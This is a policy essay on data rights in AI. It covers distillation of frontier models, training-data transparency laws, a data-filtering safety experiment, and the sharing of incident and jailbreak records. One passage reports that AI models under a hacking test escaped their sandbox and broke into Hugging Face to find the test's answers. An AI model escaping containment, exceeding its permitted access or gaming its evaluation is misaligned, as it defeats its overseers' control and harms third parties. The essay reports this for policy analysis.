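The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed American developers' improving safeguards against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). An American rule in force since 19 November restricts Chinese firms' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad and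 could push the release into 2027. The sources are anonymous, but the delay suggests that at least one entrant relies heavily on other firms' outputs.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. The student learns by minimising

loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

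Here *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. In ordinary training, *p* is 1 for the word that came next in the text and 0 for every other word. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90 percent probability as Australia's capital and "Sydney" 8 percent, the student also learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake.

Developers rarely show customers these probabilities in full, so distillers now mostly collect answers, along with the teacher's reasoning when they can get it. According to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), they also use strong models to grade a student's attempts at a task. In a simple case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples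 to train a model from Alibaba (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

Training on another model's answers, known as distilling, is attractive because it is cheap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of making about 13 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. Assuming 3,000 tokens per answer and a price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $1 million, less than 1 percent of MiniMax's research computing bill for nine months of 2025. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra that distilling is "vastly cheaper" than hiring experts and gives much of the same quality.

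How far distillation closes the gap with leading models depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems that leading models solve almost perfectly, its score rose from 0.76 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, closing about half the gap. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.43 percent, so nearly all of the gain came from seeing the reasoning. On MATH, a harder test, worked solutions raised the score from 1 percent to between 12 and 16 percent, closing a small part of the gap, and final answers alone raised it to 11.25 percent. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since a starting score below 1 percent suggests that the model was not yet giving answers in the expected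 form.

GLM-5.5 is about a thousand times larger than that student, and evidence about models of its size is indirect. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Beren thinks distilled data mostly provide a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's figures also suggest that distillation isn't the whole explanation. It counted 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, far fewer than by MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's best.

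### What protects a model's answers

Developers rely first on contracts to control who trains on their models' outputs. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without its permission. A developer that buys conversations from other people's accounts may never have accepted these terms. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

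Technical defences affect every user. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), developers can limit what a model returns, watch for suspicious patterns of queries, or alter answers to make them less useful for training. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from editing a conversation's history, which distillers had done to draw out Claude's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, and generally less still from bare answers, which is a reason to protect the reasoning in particular.

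Distillers are hard to spot, however. Anthropic says that Alibaba used 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. That is about 27 per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make.

Copyright probably gives developers little control over who trains on their models' answers. American law protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship, and OpenAI's terms assign the user whatever rights the company has in an answer. The EU database right is no more promising. It protects investment in collecting existing data, but a model creates its answers. It also generally excludes companies based outside the EU, and most frontier developers are American.

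Trade secret law is a closer question. Sokhansanj doubts that it covers ordinary answers, since anyone with an account can obtain them, but accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this in July 2026, but Anthropic has since alleged that distillers were extracting reasoning at scale. If true, that would strengthen a trade secret claim, though courts have not settled the question.

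Computer-fraud law may be a developer's most useful tool against distillation. In 2021 the US Supreme Court read the main statute as punishing people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, so breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate it. Sokhansanj argues that a distiller that opens accounts under false names after the developer has blocked it might well be liable.

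### Washington's measures

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek, according to Defense One (2026). On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum commits the government to share information with American developers and explore ways of holding foreign copiers accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its K3 model. He did not explain how the government knew, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

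The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, if the querying also meets one of three conditions:

- It gets around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions.
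- It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms that forbid training other models on the outputs.

The last condition lets each developer write part of the definition in its own terms of service. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but objects to this, because these terms are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. The bill applies to any foreign person who carries out an attack, wherever they are based. A start-up in Paris that trained on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could therefore fall under the bill, but a start-up in Boston that did the same could not.

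The bill would put offenders on a public list and let the government restrict exports to them or freeze their assets. It leaves all of this to the state and gives neither OpenAI nor Anthropic a claim of its own. Two narrower bipartisan proposals do not appear to create one either. One would let developers share information about attacks, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides. Uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such sharing. The other would have the federal standards agency write guidance.

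By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to its export blacklist because of distillation. Z.ai was already on the list and still built what the standards agency called the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. In a joint report of 20 November with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends penalizing illicit extraction and finds that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models.

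### Should developers own the answers?

One argument for stronger protection is that if a rival can copy much of a model's ability for a few million dollars, it can undercut the company that spent billions. A sponsor of the guidance bill told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Customers already pay for the answers, so the worry is that copying weakens the incentive to do the training that makes good answers possible. So far that incentive looks ample, since American developers greatly increased their spending on computing in the same year they reported mass copying. Nobody can measure whether they would have spent more without the copying. If technical defences did delay GLM-5.5, developers can protect much of their lead without a new right.

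Maldonado adds that distilled models may gain a frontier model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, because a distiller collects useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals. But much of the danger comes from releasing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The House committee estimates that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's open model with a few thousand dollars of computing, which would be true even if Z.ai had not copied anyone. Sokhansanj wants government evaluators to measure how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities before Congress goes further.

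Critics also point out that American developers who object to distillation trained on other people's work without asking. The two cases differ in some ways. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot serves a different purpose from a newspaper, while a distilled chatbot serves the same purpose as its teacher, much as Ross's search engine served the same purpose as Westlaw. OpenAI's objection to distillation also rests on a contract that its customers accepted. But the Times's terms also limit copying, and developers do not treat those terms as a reason to stop training on copies found elsewhere. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this.

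The effect on entrants is the more serious objection. The present terms mostly hold back firms that obey them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American start-up that lawfully used text from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling, and could not have made equivalent use of GPT or Claude. A property right would also bind people who had never opened an account. The web now contains a great deal of unlabelled text written by models, so any developer that crawled it might infringe without knowing. Sokhansanj expects such a right to concentrate AI further, since the leaders could learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. A payment right would let entrants train on the text for a fee, but it would not satisfy a developer whose aim is to keep competitors out.

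### Who holds the users' side

OpenAI and Anthropic both train on consumers' chats, subject to each user's choice, but they promise business customers more protection. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, report that OpenAI promises not to use business customers' content "to develop or improve the Services" unless those customers explicitly agree, and that Anthropic promises not to train models on its business customers' content.

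These promises leave gaps. If a law firm uploads a draft contract, the draft is clearly an input, so the developer has promised not to train on it. But the developer's summary of how thousands of lawyers use the product may be neither an input nor an output under the agreements' definitions, and testing the next model on the draft may not count as training. The firm would struggle to detect a breach, and developers can usually change their terms unilaterally. Anthropic already withholds Fable 5 from customers who insist that it retain none of their data, though it says it needs the data for safety work and does not train on it. Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether any developer exploits these gaps.

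Customers have few other legal protections. A trade secret claim must identify a specific secret, but much of the data's value lies in patterns across many conversations. In January 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a user's claim that OpenAI had taken methods she developed while talking to ChatGPT, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business association. American antitrust law generally lets a company demand data as a condition of service. The EU has been stricter with Amazon, which promised after an investigation to stop using its sellers' private data to compete with them. Lawmakers later wrote that promise into the Digital Markets Act, but the Act's list of regulated services does not include AI.

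A developer with many users may gain a growing lead, because their conversations improve the model and a better model attracts more users. Records from coding tools are probably the most useful, because they can show whether a proposed fix worked. However, no developer has published how much such data improve its models. The most valuable customers have contracts that bar developers from training on their data, and OpenAI once led Google with far less user data.

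An entrant cannot buy OpenAI's logs, but it can pay experts for data, distil a stronger model, or buy conversations from users. If developers owned their models' answers, they could block both distillation and the sale of those conversations. A user who wanted to sell a year of conversations to a rival could offer only the questions, which are worth much less without the replies.

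## Would data rights make training data harder to inspect?

Safety researchers want to see a model's training data because it can show why the model behaves as it does and whether its test scores are meaningful, but few developers let them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least.

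### What researchers look for

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers during training can score well without the ability the test measures. Anyone who has the training text can check for this. *The Common Pile v0.1* left Winogrande, a test of common sense, out of its model evaluations because its openly licensed corpus contained that test. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

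Models also memorise personal details. If a chatbot gives a plausible phone number for a named person, a tester can't tell from the answer whether the model memorised it or made it up, but searching the corpus would usually show which. Researchers also search the corpus for dangerous material, such as papers on the mutations that help bird flu spread through the air between mammals. They want to trace unwanted behaviour to its source too, which they can do most convincingly by comparing a model trained with a batch of documents to one trained without it.

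*The German Commons* (2025), which introduces an openly licensed German corpus, says that people who rely on models trained on closed data "can only trust, but not verify" that the data contain no test questions or copyrighted text.

### An experiment on hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an open-weight model's safeguards are harder to remove if its training data contains nothing about hazardous biology.

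The researchers started with 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web pages, and 50 billion tokens of more specialised text for the last phase of training. They used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then removed every document in the main corpus that contained two or more of these terms, about 8.4 percent of the total. For the last phase, they also tried a gentler method, using a small classifier to check the suspicious documents and keeping the roughly half that it classed as safe. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

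They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text and gave them multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the standard test, so they dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The filtered models scored much lower on hazardous biology than the unfiltered one, and did no better than chance in a harder format that hid the other options. On other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

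Next, the researchers tried to undo the filtering by training their models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it easily, so filtering does little against a user whose model can search the web. A frontier model is also far larger than the models tested and might be able to work out some of the missing facts.

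The experiment required a corpus that the researchers could read, edit and train on repeatedly. Several frontier developers say they also filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

DCLM consists of web pages, most of which were never licensed for training by their authors. If courts had strictly enforced an exclusive right, the researchers would have needed permission from those authors. The EU's research exception would not have been enough, because the team also published its filtered corpus.

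### When sources become evidence

The information that helps a safety researcher also helps a plaintiff. A newspaper has to show that a developer copied its articles, and a developer that publishes its sources does much of that work for the newspaper. A developer has a financial reason to publish if

*B* + *f* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D* + *K*

*B* is what the developer gains from being open, for example from customers who want to know what they are buying, and *f* is the fine it can expect for staying silent. On the other side, *p*₁ is the chance that rights holders win damages if the developer publishes its sources, *p*₀ is their chance if it doesn't, *D* is the damages, and *K* is what the developer loses when rivals learn about its methods.

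Suppose that a developer faces a claim for $1.5 billion, the size of the *Bartz* settlement, and that publishing raises the plaintiffs' chance of winning from 20 to 60 percent (both invented figures). Openness would cost the developer $600 million in expected damages. A stronger right increases this cost by raising *D*. Where the law lets developers train freely, *D* is zero and the only cost is what the developer loses to rivals.

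The history of The Pile fits this mechanism. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published this corpus in 2020 and named its 22 sources. One was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them pirated. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), The Pile drew criticism for including copyrighted works and later went offline. Rights holders had sent takedown notices under American copyright law. Companies that had already downloaded the corpus could keep using it, but researchers lost the public copy they needed to study the resulting models.

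Meta named Books3 as a source in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model. The authors who sued in *Kadrey v. Meta* that July cited the paper in their complaint. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that mentioned only publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of that paper before the authors sued, so the suit can't have caused the change, although Meta may have anticipated one.

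### How much secrecy is about lawsuits?

The average score on the transparency index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Lawsuits multiplied over the same period, but the drop after 2024 is weak evidence that they made companies more secretive. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues replaced or changed 91 of the 100 questions and made many of them stricter, and only 7 companies sent in reports, down from 14 the year before.

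Differences among companies in 2025 are more informative. IBM and xAI operate under the same American copyright law, yet IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open, probably because their customers ask more questions. Some companies that released their models' weights were among the most open, but others were fairly closed, with DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30. Companies were also very secretive about the computing they used for training, which no copyright holder can sue over.

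In March 2023, before any novelist or newspaper had sued it, OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that the large developers all train on roughly the same public web pages, so listing their main websites would reveal no real trade secrets. If so, disclosing the information that rights holders most want would do developers little competitive harm, and fear of lawsuits is the likelier reason for withholding it. Open Future also suggests that developers were stalling, each waiting for another to publish first.

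In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab noticed that the EU summaries mentioned none of the sources then at issue in lawsuits over training. For example, Reddit had sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary gave no information about the sites it scraped. This is weaker evidence that liability discourages disclosure than it may seem, partly because no provider had named any of the websites it crawled.

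*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes developers' secrecy to both competition and liability, but nobody has measured the share of each. Liability is probably the main reason developers don't name the websites and books they train on. Competition seems to better explain why they don't disclose how they filter and mix the data, which is what a safety researcher studying hazardous biology would most want to know.

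### Rights as a reason to disclose

Rights holders can also make training data easier to inspect. They have money and lobbyists, and lawmakers have required disclosure largely for their benefit, as with the EU's summaries of training content. The European Commission says in its notice on the template for these summaries that they may also help researchers study a model's limitations and risks. Lawsuits also make some facts public, such as the number of pirated books Anthropic had downloaded, which came out in *Bartz*. The parties usually keep the training data itself confidential, though.

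The Commission designed the template to protect trade secrets. Developers must list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, while small firms may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains. For text, images and each other type of media, developers choose one of three broad ranges for the amount they used, and they need not reveal the mix of sources. They disclose little about licensed data, on the reasoning that the rights holders already know about the deal. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that firms did not know whether to apply the 10 percent rule to each type of content or to all of it together, and that the vague wording might encourage them to disclose less.

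In March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish summaries began, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from a leading developer, though small open-source teams had already published theirs. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce the duty, and by 7 August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries. Later that month the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and another 46 models apparently lack one. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

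This sequence suggests that developers respond to the prospect of a fine, but the summaries they publish are poor. The lab gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. It gave an A+ on both measures to one summary from Pleias, a French developer that trains on openly licensed text and has little to fear from publishing its sources.

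The largest possible fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, the maximum would be $135 million, much less than the $600 million that disclosure costs in the example above. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. Withholding information may therefore become more expensive than disclosing it for the largest developers, if the Commission is willing to impose fines of that size.

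California's disclosure law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data under 12 headings, including where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. PYMNTS reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described the data broadly, without details of particular datasets.

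xAI sued to block the law. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A federal court rejected the challenge in March, and xAI has appealed. A company worried about rivals would make this argument, but so would one worried about copyright suits.

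### Presuming infringement

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), the European Parliament's March 2026 resolution also called for a presumption that a developer that breaches its disclosure duties has infringed copyright. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence.

The presumption would raise *p*₀, the plaintiffs' chance of winning when the developer stays silent. In the example, if *p*₀ also rose to 60 percent, the $600 million cost of publishing would disappear. The developer would then gain nothing by hiding its sources, however large the damages. A fixed fine deters hiding less as damages grow, so the presumption suits strong rights better.

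The presumption has some weaknesses. It would apply only in European courts, whereas a list of sources published in Europe can also be used as evidence in a New York court. If the disclosure duty is vague, a developer can avoid the presumption by publishing a vague summary, so the presumption's value depends on how much detail the duty requires. And a small developer with poor records might struggle to prove that it never used a work.

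Lawmakers could also reduce the incentive to hide sources by basing payment on a developer's revenue, as India's proposal does. A developer would owe the same share whatever it trained on, so naming a source would not increase its bill. The body that divides the money would still need to know which works developers used, so it would have a reason to ask for records. A price per work would restore the incentive to hide sources, because developers would owe less for each source they left out.

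### Are the summaries detailed enough for safety work?

The EU summaries were not mainly for safety researchers, and they fall well short of what those researchers need.

| Purpose | What a researcher needs | What an EU summary offers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leaked test questions | Text to search | Names of large public datasets, often without the version |
| Finding memorised personal details | Text to search | General description of user data and scraped pages |
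| Assessing dangerous material | The filter, and the share of text it removed | Steps taken against illegal content, though most biology papers are legal |
| Tracing a behaviour | The full corpus and its mix, for retraining | Broad size ranges, and the names of some models used to generate data |

The missing version matters because Common Crawl publishes a new copy of the web every month or so. A researcher who knows only the name cannot download the same pages and check whether a particular one was in the training data. The last row is the most promising, since the name of a teacher model may suggest where a student model picked up an unwanted behavior.

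*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces these laws partly to academics who promoted data disclosure as nutrition labels for AI. Such labels can help people compare models, but researchers who want to test the data for problems need the data itself. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that more detail about the data's contents would be enough, because the summaries don't show why developers chose some data and rejected others.

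Researchers could instead inspect a corpus under supervision, at the developer's premises and bound by confidentiality. They could search the full text without handing evidence to plaintiffs, so stronger copyright would do less to discourage developers from allowing it. However, other researchers could not repeat their work, and a developer that chose its own inspectors could avoid critical ones.

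### Openly licensed corpora

A developer that trains only on text it may freely republish can open its corpus to anyone. *The Common Pile*, a successor to The Pile that EleutherAI helped make, has 30 sources, including patents, court opinions, scientific papers, computer code and transcripts of 470,000 hours of video. Its creators tested it by training two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

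The first Comma model beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, although those models were trained on unlicensed text. It was strong on code and academic knowledge and weaker on everyday situations, probably because the corpus contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. The second Comma model was about as good as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, but reaching 2 trillion tokens required repeating some sources up to 16 times.

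When the results came out in June 2025, Llama 2 was almost two years old. Qwen3 8B, a current model of similar size from Alibaba, had trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. *The Common Pile* calls this comparison unreliable because Qwen3's training budget was at least 18 times larger. But that difference is much of the problem for a developer, who can't buy more openly licensed text when the supply runs out. Frontier models are far larger than these models, and they also learn from expert-written examples and other models' outputs, which the Common Pile leaves out. Nobody has shown that openly licensed text alone could produce a frontier model.

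Later corpora have mostly added other languages. *The German Commons* contains 154 billion tokens, and *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) covers mainly Dutch. Corpus makers disagree on whether text counts as open if its licence requires anyone who adapts it to share the result on the same terms, as Wikipedia's does. The Common Pile includes such text. The Dutch corpus excludes it because its makers assume that a model might legally be an adaptation of its training text, which would require a company to share the model. If courts adopted that view, the supply of text for commercial models would shrink further.

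Openly licensed corpora are already good enough for many safety experiments. O'Brien and colleagues learned a lot about filtering from models about the size of Comma, and researchers can study memorisation with similar models. The findings may not apply to frontier models, and researchers cannot use them to tell whether a particular document was in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

Most developers that call their models open do not go this far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

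Paying for data does not make them open either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose developers list every source and its share of the training mix so that others can rebuild the corpus. The exception is Genios, a German collection used under a commercial licence. It makes up 1.3 percent of the tokens in the first phase of training, and the developers are allowed to publish only aggregate statistics about it. A data right that moved developers from scraping to licensing could therefore reduce their fear of lawsuits and still leave researchers unable to read the text.

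## Would data rights help or hinder the sharing of incident, test and hazard data?

Most owners of training text, such as newspapers and novelists, are outside the AI industry. Incident, test and hazard data are held by the developers whose models misbehaved, the groups that wrote the tests, and the laboratories that ran the experiments. These holders can already keep their data secret, so an exclusive right would help safety mainly if it made them more willing to share them.

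### Arrow's disclosure problem

Data rights might help sharing by easing a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. Suppose a small security firm finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards of most chatbots. If it explains the method to a developer, the developer can fix its model without paying, but if the explanation is vague, the developer can't tell whether the method is worth buying. With an exclusive right, the firm could explain everything and sue if the developer used the method without a licence.

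The holder gains from showing the data if

*e* × *P* > *c*

Suppose a holder could sell its data for $500,000, but showing them to a buyer would lose it $100,000, for example through lawsuits, embarrassment or help to a rival. If a property right raises the holder's chance of collecting the price once the buyer has seen the data from 10 to 60 percent, it turns an expected loss of $50,000 into an expected gain of $200,000. But the right does almost nothing when nobody would pay for the data, or when showing them would do the holder great harm.

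Patents provide some evidence that the problem is real. In 2008, Gans, Hsu and Stern found that start-ups became much more likely to license their technology once the patent office had approved their patents. The EU database right had no such visible effect, and experts told the European Commission that companies generally ignored it when they wrote contracts. This is a weak test of Arrow's argument, though, because a seller can let a customer try a few records without giving away the whole database. Users also told the Commission that one of the right's main benefits was access to databases that nobody would otherwise have created or made available, but this was their impression and no one has measured it.

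Companies that trust each other can often manage with a confidentiality agreement. A property right adds most when companies don't know each other, or when data leaks to someone who hasn't signed an agreement.

### Incident reports

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked their isolated test environment to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might store the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

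OpenAI holds the records of what its models did, and Hugging Face holds the records of what happened on its servers. Other developers could learn a lot from both, but nobody pays for such records, and a developer that publishes them risks lawsuits and investigations. With *P* near zero and *c* large, an exclusive right would not lead OpenAI to share more. It could reduce sharing if the owner could object when a regulator passed the records to another developer or a researcher published extracts. The EU database right probably wouldn't cover these records, since a company creates them by running its own tests. A broader right, like the "data producer's right" that the Commission floated in 2017, might cover them, and then OpenAI and Hugging Face could each claim to own the record of the same break-in.

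When companies can keep AI incidents secret, the public depends on luck to learn of them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, says that people learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by developers, hacked companies and government evaluators. Anthropic and Meta have since reported incidents of their own. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The number of incidents that companies have not disclosed is unknown.

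California and New York have each created a duty to report, and the think tank report *Trust but Verify* (2026) names Illinois as another with a similar framework. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
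|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public access to the reports | No | No |
| Trade secrets, when officials pass a report on | Officials must "strongly consider" the risk | Officials may consider the risk |
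| Yearly anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who manage these risks | No |

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included whistleblower protection and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's law was also stronger before the technology industry lobbied against it.

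California's reporting duty did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which a state official told lawmakers "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law covers a short list of severe events, such as deaths and injuries, and leaves out what happens during a safety evaluation. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

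Trade secrets limit who can read an incident report more than whether a developer files one. The bill the California Legislature passed lets a developer black out trade secrets in the safety documents it publishes, if it explains why and keeps the originals for five years. The bill gives no similar permission for the incident reports a developer sends to the state, but the public cannot request those reports, and the state's yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an account detailed enough to be useful would often identify the company. The state will probably have to remove much of what other developers could learn from.

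The reports also contain little detail. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. California requires the same four items. They don't include the logs an engineer would need to prevent another escape.

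GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training and testing, with independent investigations of serious cases and rules on what data developers must preserve. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues against including near misses. It warns that broad duties would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers a duty to report. Its members have an interest in narrow rules because they would have to file the reports, but the point about sharing between companies is sound.

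Since 1976 NASA has collected American pilots' reports of near misses and removed their names, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional mistakes that pilots report promptly. GovAI proposes trying a similar safe harbour for AI developers. In November 2026 California's government recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a power to order shutdowns, none of which is law yet. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. *Trust but Verify* presents laws like SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, which works only if the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

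### Records of misuse

Developers keep records of people who try to use their models for fraud, hacking or more serious harm, and of "jailbreaks", the prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Sharing these records is useful because someone banned by one company can open an account with another, and a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. But the records contain users' private conversations, reveal a product's weaknesses to competitors, and could teach attackers if they leaked.

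In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share such information. Six companies take part so far: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information on flaws in models, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards.

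This is a contractual answer to Arrow's problem. Each company can share its data without charging for it, because the others share theirs in return and have promised not to use what they receive for anything else. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used this information to prepare guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements", but doesn't say how many items were shared or give an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies share their most important findings or only the convenient ones.

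An exclusive right would give a member a stronger claim against an outsider who obtained the data without signing the agreement. It might also give members a reason to charge for collections they now swap for free. Companies outside the Forum would be harmed most. A developer like MiniMax has fewer staff to find jailbreaks and needs other developers' lists more, but the Forum has only announced plans to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members.

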